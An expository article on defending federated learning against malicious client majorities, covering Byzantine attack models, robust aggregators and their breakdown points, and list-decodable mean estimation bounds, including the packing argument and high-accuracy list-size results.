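# List-Decodable Learning and Federated Learning with a Malicious Majority

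## What happens in a round of federated learning, and what can malicious clients do?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks, and a central server coordinates them. In each round, clients train the model a little on their own data and send back only the resulting changes to the model, which the server combines. Because the server never sees the data, it cannot directly check that a change came from real training, and anyone who controls a client can send whatever they like. There are many defences against a few malicious clients, but almost all of them fail once malicious clients outnumber honest ones.

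List-decodable learning is a branch of learning theory that deals with data when more than half of it may be corrupt. No method can then reliably identify the single right answer, so a list-decodable method returns several candidates and guarantees that at least one is accurate. *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to federated learning by having the server keep a list of models instead of one. How well this protects against malicious clients depends on the details of training and on what the attacker can do.

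### One round of training

Here, a model is a vector w of d numbers, called its parameters. Training lowers the loss, a measure of the model's errors on the data, usually by stochastic gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, on a small random sample of the data and moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, spread this work over phones and named the approach federated learning. At the start of a round, their server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters. Each chosen client runs some steps of gradient descent from those parameters on its own data and sends back the result. The server averages the results, weighting each client by the number of training examples it holds,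 and uses the average as the new model in the next round.

Write uᵢ for the client update, the difference between the parameters that client i ends with and those it received. If all m clients take part with equal amounts of data, the server computes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ)/m

and does so for T rounds. The clients take many steps between averages because bandwidth is scarce. A phone might upload at 1 MB per second or less, while computation on it costs next to nothing, and the extra local work let McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. It is not obvious that averaging the parameters of neural networks makes sense at all. They found that it goes badly wrong for two digit-recognising networks trained from different random starts, and works well when both start from the same parameters, which the broadcast ensures.

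They set aside the problem of clients that send corrupted updates. Suppose the model has a single parameter and there are five clients. Four are honest and send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, so the honest average is 1.0. The owner of the fifth wants the server to apply −10, which requires the five updates to sum to −50. The honest updates sum to 4, so the fifth client sends −54, and the average is (4 − 54)/5 = −10. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server computes a weighted sum with non-zero weights, one client can make it output any target vector. With m clients and equal weights, the attacker sends m times the target, minus the sum of everyone else's updates. An attacker who cannot see the other updates can still get close to the target. In this example, sending −50 gives an average of −9.2.

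An attack can work without sending values like −54, which a server might discard as absurd. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits across ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit. They then added malicious clients that followed the training procedure faithfully but used images of 1s labeled as 7s. With one such client, the final model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, it classified 96.2% of them as 7s, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Two malicious clients were enough because only one honest client had any images of 1s.

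### The Byzantine client

Theorists prefer a worst-case model, in which a Byzantine client may send any vector. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem, a 1982 puzzle about commanders who must agree on a plan while traitors among them send false messages. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the server's algorithm and the honest clients' updates, and that all the Byzantine clients can work together. A guarantee that holds under these assumptions also covers milder problems, such as a broken sensor or the relabelled digits above. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) reserves "Byzantine" for clients that can also cheat in the cryptographic protocol that adds up the updates, and uses "update poisoning" for cases where the client only sends a false vector.

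In the model that Liu and colleagues use, a Byzantine client cannot corrupt other clients, alter their messages or stop those messages from reaching the server, and the server itself is reliable. A Byzantine client also gains nothing by staying silent, because Blanchard's server counts a missing update as zero, and a LiD-FL server can ignore it or make one up. The attacker can therefore influence training only through the contents of its own clients' messages. The fraction α of the m clients that are honest stays the same in every round.

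### Robust aggregators

The usual defence is to replace the average with a robust aggregator, a rule whose output a few extreme updates cannot move far. With the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle of the m values it received for each parameter. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses this rule and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, in which the server drops a fixed fraction of the values from each end and averages the rest. Pillutla and colleagues use the geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the updates is smallest. The ordinary mean minimises the total squared distance, so a remote update affects it far more. Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, selects the submitted update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of malicious clients the server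 prepares for. On the five numbers above, including −54, the median, the geometric median and Krum all give 0.9. The trimmed mean, with one value cut from each end, gives 0.87.

Without Krum's restriction to near neighbours, two attackers can beat the rule. Suppose the server instead chooses the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, and a sixth client joins, colluding with the one that sends −54. If the newcomer sends −10, the six updates average exactly −10. The average always minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server picks the newcomer's update. Krum would reject that update because it has no near neighbours. (Krum's theorem requires m greater than 2f + 2, so six clients are one too few, but Krum still selects an honest update here.) In practice, engineers tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. *Byzantine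 Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

All of these rules assume an honest majority. If three of the five clients are malicious and all send −10, while the honest clients send 0.9 and 1.0, the median and the geometric median are both −10. Krum also picks −10 if the server has prepared for one attacker, because the distance between the three identical updates is zero. The protection also weakens as the honest majority shrinks. For the geometric median, Pillutla and colleagues cite a classical bound. Its distance from the true value is at most 2α/(2α − 1) times that of the farthest honest update, where α is the fraction of clients that are honest. This factor is 3 when three quarters of the clients are honest and 51 when 51% are. Newer rules also require an honest majority. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) assumes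 that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit on the malicious fraction at one half for any rule, unless the server has additional knowledge about the data.

If anyone can enrol, an attacker can join under many invented identities and gain a majority without breaking into any devices. This is called a Sybil attack. Fung and colleagues point out that every client has equal influence, so an attacker with enough fake clients can overpower any number of real ones.

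### Aggregation as mean estimation

The server's task reduces to an old statistical problem. Let g be the true gradient at the current parameters, meaning the gradient of the loss averaged over the whole population the data come from. Suppose every honest client draws n examples from that population and computes one gradient at the broadcast parameters. It then sends g plus mean-zero noise whose size shrinks as 1/√n. Malicious clients send arbitrary points. The server therefore receives m points in d-dimensional space, of which αm are scattered around g and the other (1 − α)m can be anywhere, and it has to estimate g.

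Bareilles and colleagues work in these terms, and credit earlier research with establishing that gradient-based robust learning and robust mean estimation are equivalent. They score a rule by the worst-case squared distance between its output and the average of the honest updates, divided by the mean squared distance of the honest updates from that average. When f of the m clients are malicious, no rule can score below f/(m − 2f). With 100 clients, this lower bound is 0.125 for 10 attackers and 24.5 for 49. With 50 attackers, no rule has a finite score.

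The translation makes list-decodable learning relevant here, since the best-developed results in list-decodable learning concern estimating a mean. But the translation assumes that the honest clients' data come from one population, and McMahan and colleagues expected data to differ between phones because each phone's data reflect its owner's habits. In the digit experiment, each honest client held a single digit, so the honest updates scattered around ten different gradients. Local training also makes the translation less accurate, because after many steps on its own data a client sends the sum of several gradients computed at points along its own path, instead of a gradient at the broadcast parameters.

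We have to assume something about the noise, because if honest points could lie anywhere, we couldn't tell them from malicious ones. The standard assumption is bounded covariance, which means that the variance of the honest points is at most σ² in every direction. In symbols, Var(v·x) ≤ σ² for every unit vector v, or equivalently Cov(x) ⪯ σ²I. If the gradient on one example has variance at most σ², then the average over a client's n examples has variance at most σ²/n. The assumption is fairly weak, since it allows skewed distributions and heavy tails. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, make it their only assumption about how the gradients are distributed.

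Honest points can lie far from g even when their covariance is bounded. If the noise has variance 1 in each of d independent coordinates, then σ = 1, yet a typical honest point is about √d from g. One small image classifier in the experiments of Ergisi and colleagues has 1,310,922 parameters, so √d is about 1,145. Suppose a tenth of the clients are malicious and all send the same point, 1,145 units from g, with the displacement spread evenly over the coordinates. Each coordinate is off by only 1, which is one standard deviation of the honest noise, and the point is no farther from g than a typical honest one. The mean nevertheless moves by more than 100 units. Zhu and colleagues note that the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all share this weakness. Under bounded covariance, their worst-case error is at least of order σ√((1 − α)d), even with an honest majority,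 whereas better estimators remove the factor √d from the part of the error that malicious clients cause. The attack does, however, raise the variance along the direction the malicious points share, from 1 to over 100,000.

Two contamination models describe how malicious points get in among the honest ones. Under additive contamination, the attacker adds (1 − α)m points to αm honest draws, which stay unchanged. Under strong contamination, the attacker inspects m honest draws and replaces any (1 − α)m of them. Ivkov and Kothari (2022), in *List-decodable Covariance Estimation*, call the strong model the harshest that researchers have studied, because the attacker also decides which honest points survive. For example, suppose α is 0.3 and the ten honest draws are −1.5, −1.0, −0.7, −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5, whose mean is 0. A strong attacker can replace the lowest seven, leaving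 three honest points whose mean is 1.07.

A Sybil attack fits the additive model because it adds fake clients and leaves the real ones unchanged. An attacker who takes over existing devices, choosing them by the data they hold, is closer to the strong model. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) also describes a weaker variant of the additive model, due to the statistician Peter Huber, in which the attacker must fix a distribution of bad points without seeing the good ones. This variant is too weak to model Byzantine clients, who know the honest updates before they send their own. According to Ivkov and Kothari, most work on list-decodable learning assumes additive contamination.

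## Why does one answer fail when most data are corrupt, and what does a short list guarantee?

Suppose exactly half of the clients are honest, and their updates form a cloud of points. The attacker, who can see those updates, picks a vector v and has each malicious client copy one honest update and shift it by v. The server receives two clouds of the same size and shape. It would have received the same points if the second cloud were honest and the attacker had made the first by shifting copies by −v. A rule that depends only on the points must give the same answer in both cases. The correct answers in the two cases are |v| apart, so the rule is off by at least |v|/2 in one of them, and the attacker can make |v| as large as they like.

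*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) starts from this symmetry. More data would not remove it. As *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* points out, even a learner that knew the distribution of the points exactly could not tell which cluster was the right one. Randomness helps only a little, because the probabilities of landing closer than |v|/2 to each of the two means add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no more than one half. An attacker who controls more than half of the clients can create the same symmetry and let any spare clients send anything.

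*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) proves that no deterministic algorithm can expose malicious clients by watching them over many rounds, because a malicious client can behave exactly as an honest client with different data would. Suppose two clients train one parameter w. Client 1 has the loss (w − 3)², and client 2 answers every query as if its loss were (w − 6)². An algorithm guaranteed to finish within 1 of the honest client's minimum must finish between 2 and 4 if client 1 is the honest one, and between 5 and 7 if client 2 is. It receives the same messages either way, so it gives the same answer and must be wrong in at least one case. A looser guarantee fails too, since the malicious client can move its minimum farther away.

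The argument works only if both cases are plausible. If prior knowledge restricts the true gradient to some region, the attacker must keep both clouds consistent with that restriction, which limits |v|. Trusted data can rule out one of the clouds.

### The breakdown point of a robust aggregator

The breakdown point of an estimator is the largest fraction of bad data it can tolerate without its error becoming unbounded. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, since one bad client can make its error unbounded. The symmetry argument shows that the breakdown point cannot exceed 1/2 for any estimator that returns a single answer, and the median reaches that limit. The LiD-FL paper accordingly gives 1/2 as the breaking point of earlier defences that train one global model with a robust aggregator.

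Accuracy suffers well before that point, because in the worst case a rule's squared error is at least f/(m − 2f) times the variance of the honest updates. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves this by interpreting the same updates in two ways. Suppose four of ten clients are attackers, and six clients send 0 while four send 1. If the six zeros are honest, the honest updates have no variance, so the rule must return exactly 0. If four of the zeros are fake instead, the honest updates are two zeros and four ones, with a mean of 2/3 and a variance of 2/9. The answer 0 then has a squared error of 4/9, which is twice the variance and matches f/(m − 2f) = 2. With five attackers and an even split of zeros and ones, either group could be the honest one, so the rule would have to return both 0 and 1.

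The same proof shows how much error can result from preparing for more attackers than are present. Suppose the server prepares for four attackers among the ten clients but only one is present. The rule must still return 0 on these inputs, and if the single fake is one of the zeros, the squared error is 0.8 times the honest variance, compared with a general lower bound of 0.125 for one attacker.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, calculated this ratio for the common aggregators, and m − 2f appears in the denominator each time. With 100 clients, and ignoring numerical constants, the ratio for the coordinate-wise median is about 1.3 with 10 attackers, 9 with 40 and 650 with 49. For the same numbers of attackers, the ratio for Krum is 1.1, 3 and 25.5.

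*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that the malicious share must stay below one half among the clients taking part in a given round. A malicious majority among all enrolled clients does no harm in a round it sits out, but a server with an honest majority overall can still sample too many malicious clients. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, at least five of the ten are malicious in about 36% of rounds.

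If an aggregator weights clients by their number of examples, the threshold applies to the share of data instead of the share of clients, according to *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), which examines networks of a few hospitals. A single hospital with more than half of the patient records is then a majority on its own.

### Ten clients in five pairs

Now let α be 0.2, with ten clients and one parameter. Two updates arrive at each of −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20. Given that two clients are honest and nearly agree, any of the five pairs may be the honest one. The mean and the median are both 0. Every other number is more than 20 away from either −20 or 20, so 0 is the best single answer in the worst case, but it can still be wrong by 20.

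With two answers, say −10 and 15, the worst error falls to 10. With three, say −15, 5 and 20, it falls to 5. A fourth answer doesn't help, because two of the five pairs must still share an entry. The attacker controls four of the pairs and can make the error much larger by placing them 1,000 apart. Any list of four or fewer answers is then at least 500 away from some pair, so only a list of five gets close to every pair. A list of three pairs chosen at random would include the honest one only three times in five.

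The same argument works for any α. Among m points there is room for k separate groups of αm points each, where k = ⌊1/α⌋ is 1/α rounded down. One group is honest, and the attacker fills the other k − 1 with shifted copies of it, keeping all the means more than 2ε apart. Any leftover clients can send anything. No single answer lies within ε of two of the means, so a list with fewer than k entries misses at least one group, which may be the honest one. The list size L must therefore be at least k. With ten clients and α = 0.3, three groups of three fit and one client is left over, so L must be at least 3. When α is above one half, the bound is 1, which robust aggregators achieve. LiD-FL needs the same minimum list size, but there it comes from counting votes.

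Cherapanamjeri, Mohanty and Yau (2021), in *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time*, describe the same obstacle using a mixture of 1/α normal distributions whose means are far apart. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) states more generally that the list must contain an estimate close to the mean of each distribution that could be the honest one.

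There can be more than 1/α possible means, because the candidate groups may overlap. Suppose the ten updates are the numbers 1 through 10, and the server knows only that the two honest ones differ by at most 1. Nine pairs qualify, with means 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 9.5. Five answers are enough to come within 0.5 of every mean, but getting any closer takes nine. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that, for small enough ε, some inputs require at least exp(C·log²(1/α)/ε²) answers to come within ε of every possible mean, where C is a fixed constant. Halving ε therefore quadruples the exponent in this bound.

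### The definition and the intuition behind it

Charikar and colleagues call a learning, estimation or optimisation problem (L, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can return a list of at most L answers, at least one of which is accurate to within ε.

Without the efficiency requirement, a server could examine every subset of αm updates that might be the honest ones. With 100 clients and α = 0.2, there are more than 10²⁰ such subsets. The list must also be short, which in this field means that L is about 1/α, or at most a polynomial in 1/α, regardless of the number of data points. Returning all the updates would break that rule, and it would also be inaccurate in high dimensions, where even the honest updates lie far from the true mean.

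List-decodable learning can estimate more than means. In the main setting of Charikar and colleagues, each data point has its own convex loss function, and the aim is to minimise the average loss over the real distribution. The list then contains complete sets of model parameters, which are closer to what a federated server needs than gradients are.

A short list can work even when fakes vastly outnumber real data because an attacker faces a trade-off between blending in and doing damage. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are honest and their updates scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the 80 malicious clients all send 0.5, the server cannot easily separate them from the honest ones, but they do little harm because the mean of all 100 updates is only about 0.4. If they all send 50, they form a cluster of their own, and the server can return both 0 and 50. The malicious clients could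 also split into several clusters, but the size of the honest group is known, so the server can ignore any cluster with fewer than 20 members. The 80 fakes can therefore support at most four false candidates that are far apart.

Fakes that resemble good data do little harm, and clustering can separate out those that clearly differ. The attacker does best by placing fakes close enough to good data that clustering can't reliably separate them, but far enough away to bias the estimate noticeably. The remaining question, as Charikar and colleagues describe it, is how far an adversary can completely obscure the structure of well-behaved data. For estimating a mean under bounded covariance, they kept the error to roughly σ/√α.

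### From noisy channels to corrupt data

Answering with a list comes from the theory of error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can undo errors in transmission. Elias (1957), in *List Decoding for Noisy Channels*, considered a channel that flips each binary digit independently with a fixed probability. His receiver lists the L most probable messages, rather than picking only the most probable one as an ordinary receiver does, and decoding succeeds if the true message is on the list. In his small example, there are four possible messages, each coded as three digits, and L is 3. The source selects message 2, coded as 011. The channel flips the middle digit, so the receiver gets 001 and lists messages 1, 2 and 3. Decoding succeeds because the list includes message 2.

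Elias wanted a simpler theory of how often decoding fails, and had no attacker in mind. When a decoder gives a single answer, errors come partly from unusually noisy transmissions and partly from weaknesses in the code. A long enough list leaves only the errors from noise, and almost all codes then do nearly as well as the best one. J. M. Wozencraft independently found one of the two main theorems.

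The same symmetry problem arises in coding theory when an adversary chooses which digits to corrupt. A received word may lie halfway between two codewords, so the receiver cannot tell which one the sender used. Coding theorists long took this as the limit on worst-case errors. In the 1990s, Madhu Sudan and then Venkatesan Guruswami and Sudan went beyond it with fast list-decoding algorithms for Reed–Solomon codes. In these codes, the message determines a curve, and the sender transmits points on it. If the curve is a straight line and only 5 of 14 received points are correct, the receiver lists every line that passes through at least 5 of the points. Two lines share at most one point, so four such lines cover at least 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14 points, and a fifth would need at least one more. The correct line is therefore on a list of at most four, even though nearly two thirds of the points are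 wrong.

In 2008, *Clustering via Similarity Functions*, by Balcan, Blum and Vempala, brought the idea into machine learning, citing Elias. Their problem was to sort objects into groups using only a measure of how similar each pair is. Imagine documents about tennis, soccer, theoretical computer science and AI. Two documents have similarity 1 if they are on the same subject, 1/2 if they are on the two different sports or the two different computing subjects, and 0 otherwise. Suppose we know that there are three groups and that every document is more similar to its own group than to anything outside it. Then either the two sports or the two computing subjects could form a single group, and the similarities don't determine which, so the algorithm can return both groupings. Balcan and colleagues defined clustering complexity as the length of the shortest list that is sure to contain a nearly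 correct grouping.

In that earlier work, the ambiguity came from missing information, and the methods tolerated only a small amount of corrupt data. Charikar and colleagues note that with k clusters, the methods tolerated a corrupt fraction of at most order 1/k. The lists also had about k^(k/γ²) entries, where γ typically shrinks as 1/√d in d dimensions. If we ignore constants, two clusters in ten dimensions would give a list of 2²⁰ entries, about a million.

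Charikar and colleagues extended list decoding to high-dimensional problems in which most of the data are corrupt. A sender can build redundancy into a code, but nobody designs the honest data, so their structure has to come from an assumption such as bounded covariance. They were also interested in datasets that have no attacker but mix several populations. We can treat any one of these populations as the honest data and the rest as corrupt. The input doesn't identify which one we chose, so the algorithm's list has to contain an answer for each population that makes up at least a fraction α of the data.

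### What the list leaves open

The guarantee covers the list as a whole and does not identify the right entry. With the five pairs above, any score the server computes from the updates is the same whichever pair is honest, so further analysis of those updates cannot identify the honest pair. Choosing the entry with the most supporters would be worse than guessing if all eight malicious clients sent the same number. Averaging the entries is no better, because the attacker chose up to four of the five and can use them to move the average anywhere.

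Elias measured this loss by assuming that a list of L candidates reaches its user in shuffled order and subtracting log L from the information that the message carries. For a list of five, the loss is about 2.3 bits. The missing information has to come from outside the untrusted data, and Charikar and colleagues expect on the order of log L verified examples to be enough.

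## How accurate can the list be, and how long must it be?

An attacker who plants decoy groups far apart can force the list size L to be at least ⌊1/α⌋, however large an error ε is allowed. If the error must be small, the list must also account for decoys that overlap the honest group, and the number of these depends on how the honest updates are distributed. These limits hold even for a server with unlimited computing power.

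### The packing argument

Suppose the honest updates follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution around the true gradient, with variance 1 in every direction. Suppose also that there are so many clients that the server knows the exact density D of all updates, honest and malicious together. A vector μ could then be the true gradient if a normal distribution around μ, scaled down to a share α of the total, fits underneath D everywhere, because the attacker could have supplied the rest.

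The server can build its list greedily, adding any possible mean that is more than ε from every entry so far, until none remain. Every possible mean, including the true one, is then within ε of some entry. Because the entries are all more than ε apart, the list can be no longer than the largest set of possible means with that spacing.

For large ε, Chen, Compton, Kane and Li's *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* sketches a short proof that bounds the size of that collection. The idea comes from Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart's *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*. Each candidate mean gets a region made up of the points closer to it than to any other candidate. If the candidates are far enough apart, the normal distribution centered at each one puts at least half of its probability in that candidate's region. D is at least α times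 that distribution, so each region holds at least α/2 of all the updates. The regions don't overlap, so their shares add up to at most 1, and there are at most 2/α candidates.

In the proof, "far enough apart" means 10√ln(1/α) standard deviations, which is about 12.7 for α = 0.2. An update from one candidate's distribution is closer to another candidate only if it falls at least 6.3 standard deviations from its mean along the line between them, which happens about once in nine billion draws. Each region therefore holds at least a tenth of the updates, so there are at most ten candidates.

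These constants are looser than they need to be. Each region holds almost 0.2 of the updates, so only five candidates fit. Five is still the limit at a separation of 3.7. With six candidates, an update would have at most a 3.2% chance of being closer to any particular other candidate than to its own, or about 16% for all five others together. The six regions would then hold at least 6 × 0.2 × 0.839 of the updates, which is impossible because it is slightly more than 1. Five models are therefore enough to guarantee an error of at most 3.7 standard deviations.

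### The best error for a short list

The argument uses only the tails of the normal distribution, meaning how rarely an honest update falls far from the mean in a given direction. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart generalized the argument. If, in every direction, at most α/20 of the honest distribution lies farther than u from its mean, then a list of order 1/α entries achieves an error of at most 2u.

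Their proof replaces the regions with groups of updates. Each candidate mean has a group containing at least a share α of the updates, nearly all of them within u of the candidate in any given direction. If two candidates are 2u apart, any update in both groups is at least u from one of the candidates along the line between them. Few updates in either group are that far from their candidate, so the groups barely overlap. With α = 0.2, the sizes of 25 such groups would add up to 5 times the data, and overlaps could make up at most 2.4 times the data. The groups would then have to cover at least 2.6 times the data, which is impossible.

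The error then depends on how fast the tails fall off. Normal tails fall off like exp(−u²/2), so u is of order √log(1/α). If we assume only bounded covariance, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the fraction of the distribution beyond u by σ²/u², which gives u = σ√(20/α). For α = 0.2, u is 10σ and the guaranteed error is 20σ. Bounds on higher moments, which limit the tails more tightly, give rates in between.

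| Honest updates | Best error, ignoring constants | At α = 0.2 | At α = 0.01 | Lists that cannot do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ/√α | 2.2σ | 10σ | Any length that depends only on α |
| Bounded fourth moments | α^(−1/4) | 1.5 | 3.2 | Any length that depends only on α |
| Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | √ln(1/α) | 1.3 | 2.1 | Lengths polynomial in 1/α |

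This settled a question that Charikar and colleagues had left open. Their error bound was of order σ√(log(2/α)/α), and they did not know whether the best dependence on α was √(1/α), √log(1/α) or something in between. The answer depends on what we assume about the honest data.

The lower bound for bounded covariance comes from the following example. Suppose each coordinate of an update is independently 1.58 with probability 0.2, −1.58 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The honest clients could be the 20% whose first coordinate is 1.58. Their mean is 1.58 in that coordinate and 0 in the rest, and their variance is at most 1 in every direction. They could also be the 20% whose second coordinate is 1.58, and so on through all d coordinates. The d possible means are 2.24 apart, so no list entry can be within 1.1 of two of them. For the image classifier with 1,310,922 parameters, a list of 600,000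 entries would have no entry within 1.1 of more than half of the possible means.

### Why neither dimension nor more clients matter

The dimension d does not appear in these errors, even though an honest update typically lies about σ√d from the true gradient. This is because the packing argument compares candidates two at a time, along the line between them, where the variance is at most σ². Neither this bound nor the total of 1 that the candidates have to share depends on d.

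More clients don't help either, because the argument already gives the server the exact density D. Some error remains even with an honest majority. As *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* explains, an attacker who controls a small fraction η of the data can make two Gaussians with means about η apart look identical. Under bounded covariance, the unavoidable error is larger, of order σ√η. Having finitely many clients adds to these errors. The guarantee from Charikar and colleagues requires at least d/α points.

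*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) studies a weaker attacker, whose bad points are ordinary draws with shifted means. Against this attacker, enough data may drive the error to zero. Byzantine clients don't have this restriction, so they can send points that make the data fit two explanations equally well.

### Buying accuracy with a longer list

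For Gaussian updates, the limit in the table applies only to lists whose length is polynomial in 1/α. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *List-Decodable Sparse Mean Estimation via Difference-of-Pairs Filtering*, described √log(1/α) as the best rate for any list whose length does not depend on the dimension. In November 2025, Chen and colleagues showed that longer lists can in fact do better. An error of ε is possible with

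L = exp(Θ(log²(1/α)/ε²))

entries, where Θ means that the exponent is correct up to a constant factor in both directions. Before this, nobody knew whether any list of dimension-independent length could bring the error close to zero.

Earlier proofs relied on finding a group of updates that overlaps the honest group and has similar moments. That approach cannot reach high accuracy because such a group might contain only the top fifth of the honest updates in some direction. If the honest updates are normally distributed, the mean of that fifth is 1.4 standard deviations above the true mean. Chen and colleagues instead use the whole shape of the distribution.

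An example with α = 0.25 and ε = 0.1 shows why the list has to grow so quickly. In the lower-bound construction, half of all the updates form a standard normal background around 0. A candidate mean lies at distance 0.2 from 0 along the first coordinate axis. Its normal distribution, scaled to a quarter of the total, fits under the background except where the first coordinate exceeds 3.57, because the background has twice the weight and is centered nearby. The part above the background is about five millionths of the total, and adding it to the data makes the candidate a possible mean.

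The other half of the data has room for more than 100,000 slivers, each along a different axis. The candidates are 0.28 apart, so no list entry can be within 0.1 of two of them, and the list therefore needs more than 100,000 entries. The construction uses one dimension per candidate, and the image classifier has more than enough dimensions. The size of a sliver is the probability in the tail of a normal distribution beyond a distance of order log(1/α)/ε. This probability shrinks exponentially in the square of that distance, which explains the form of the exponent.

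### Why the list need not be longer still

The proof of the upper bound uses the same regions as the packing argument, called Voronoi cells. Let qᵢ be the share of candidate i's normal distribution that falls in its own cell. The shares of the updates in the cells add up to 1, so the qᵢ add up to at most 1/α. When the candidates are close together, the cells are narrow and each qᵢ may be small, so many more candidates might fit. The proof therefore has to show that the qᵢ cannot all be too small.

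Chen and colleagues use the packing argument to divide the problem into about 1/α balls, each with a radius of order √log(1/α), and centre one of them on the origin. Let pᵢ be the probability that candidate μᵢ has the largest inner product with a random vector x drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each draw has one such candidate, so the pᵢ add up to 1.

If we shift cell i so that its mean is at the origin, it contains every x for which candidate i wins. It also contains every point within ε/2 of them, because the candidates are at least ε apart. So qᵢ is at least the probability of candidate i's winning set thickened by ε/2.

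By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all sets with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability from this thickening. When ε = 1, the thickening is 0.5. A half-space with a probability of one in a thousand begins 3.09 standard deviations from the centre, and moving its boundary in to 2.59 multiplies its probability by 4.8. For a half-space with a probability of one in a million, the factor is 10.5. A longer list makes the winning sets smaller, so thickening multiplies their probability by a larger factor.

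For simplicity, suppose all the pᵢ are equal. With α = 0.25, the qᵢ can add up to at most 4, so thickening can increase the probabilities at most fourfold. For ε = 1, this limits the list to about 280 candidates. In general, thickening increases the probabilities of l equally likely winners by a factor of at least exp(cε√log l) for some constant c. This factor cannot exceed 1/α, and solving for l gives the formula in the theorem.

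The pᵢ need not be equal, and the argument would fail for a sequence such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., because most of the probability would be in a few large sets that gain little. Sudakov's inequality, a result about the maximum of many Gaussian variables, rules out such sequences. It implies that if l candidates are at least ε apart, the expected winning inner product is at least of order ε√log l, whereas with the halving sequence it would stay below a fixed limit however long the list became.

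Applying this reasoning once to the whole ball gives a list of length exp(C·log⁴(1/α)/ε⁶), which is too long. Chen and colleagues get the sharper bound by covering the candidates with smaller and smaller balls, halving the radius at each step until it reaches ε. Each step multiplies the number of balls by at most exp(C·log²(1/α)/r²), where r is the current radius. The exponents add up, and the last few steps contribute nearly all of the sum.

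### The price of accuracy

The theorem does not specify the constant in the exponent. If it were 1, the list sizes for α = 0.25 would be as follows.

| Error ε, in standard deviations | List size L |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 |
| 0.25 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 0.1 | 3 × 10⁸³ |

These figures show the rate of growth and are not actual requirements. A constant of one half would still give more than 10⁴¹ entries for ε = 0.1.

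Linear regression has a similar trade-off between error and list size. If the list may have (1/α)^k entries, the best error for the mean of a Gaussian is of order √(log(1/α)/k). For regression with noise of standard deviation σ, *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) proves that the error is at least of order σ/(α√(k·log(1/α))), over a limited range of k and in sufficiently many dimensions. Both expressions fall only as 1/√k, so halving either one requires raising the list size to the fourth power. The regression bound also grows much faster as α shrinks.

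Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes the high-accuracy list. It needs about d^(C·log L) + exp(L) data points, and its running time has a similar first term and a second term that is doubly exponential in roughly log L. If α and ε are fixed, both costs are polynomial in d, which no earlier method had achieved for small errors. The polynomial is hopeless for a neural network, though. For the image classifier, with a list of 2,200 and C = 1, the first term alone is about 10⁴⁷, and each data point would be a client. (Efficient algorithms for the standard error rates are far less demanding.)

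A server that keeps only about 1/α models therefore has an error of at least order σ√log(1/α). If the updates are known to have only bounded covariance, the error is of order σ/√α, and a longer list improves it by at most a constant factor until the length is comparable to the number of parameters. The high-accuracy theorem requires Gaussian updates with a known covariance. Averaging over many examples brings an honest update closer to a Gaussian, but it doesn't give clients with different kinds of data a common mean.

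Even where the theorem applies, training a long list takes a lot of communication. At four bytes per parameter, one update to the classifier takes 5.2 MB. If every client had to send an update for every model, a phone uploading at 1 MB per second would need 26 seconds for five models and more than three hours for 2,200. Reducing σ improves accuracy with less communication. If each client averages over 100 times as many examples, σ and the error both fall by a factor of ten, while the list stays the same length.

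## How does an algorithm find the list in many dimensions?

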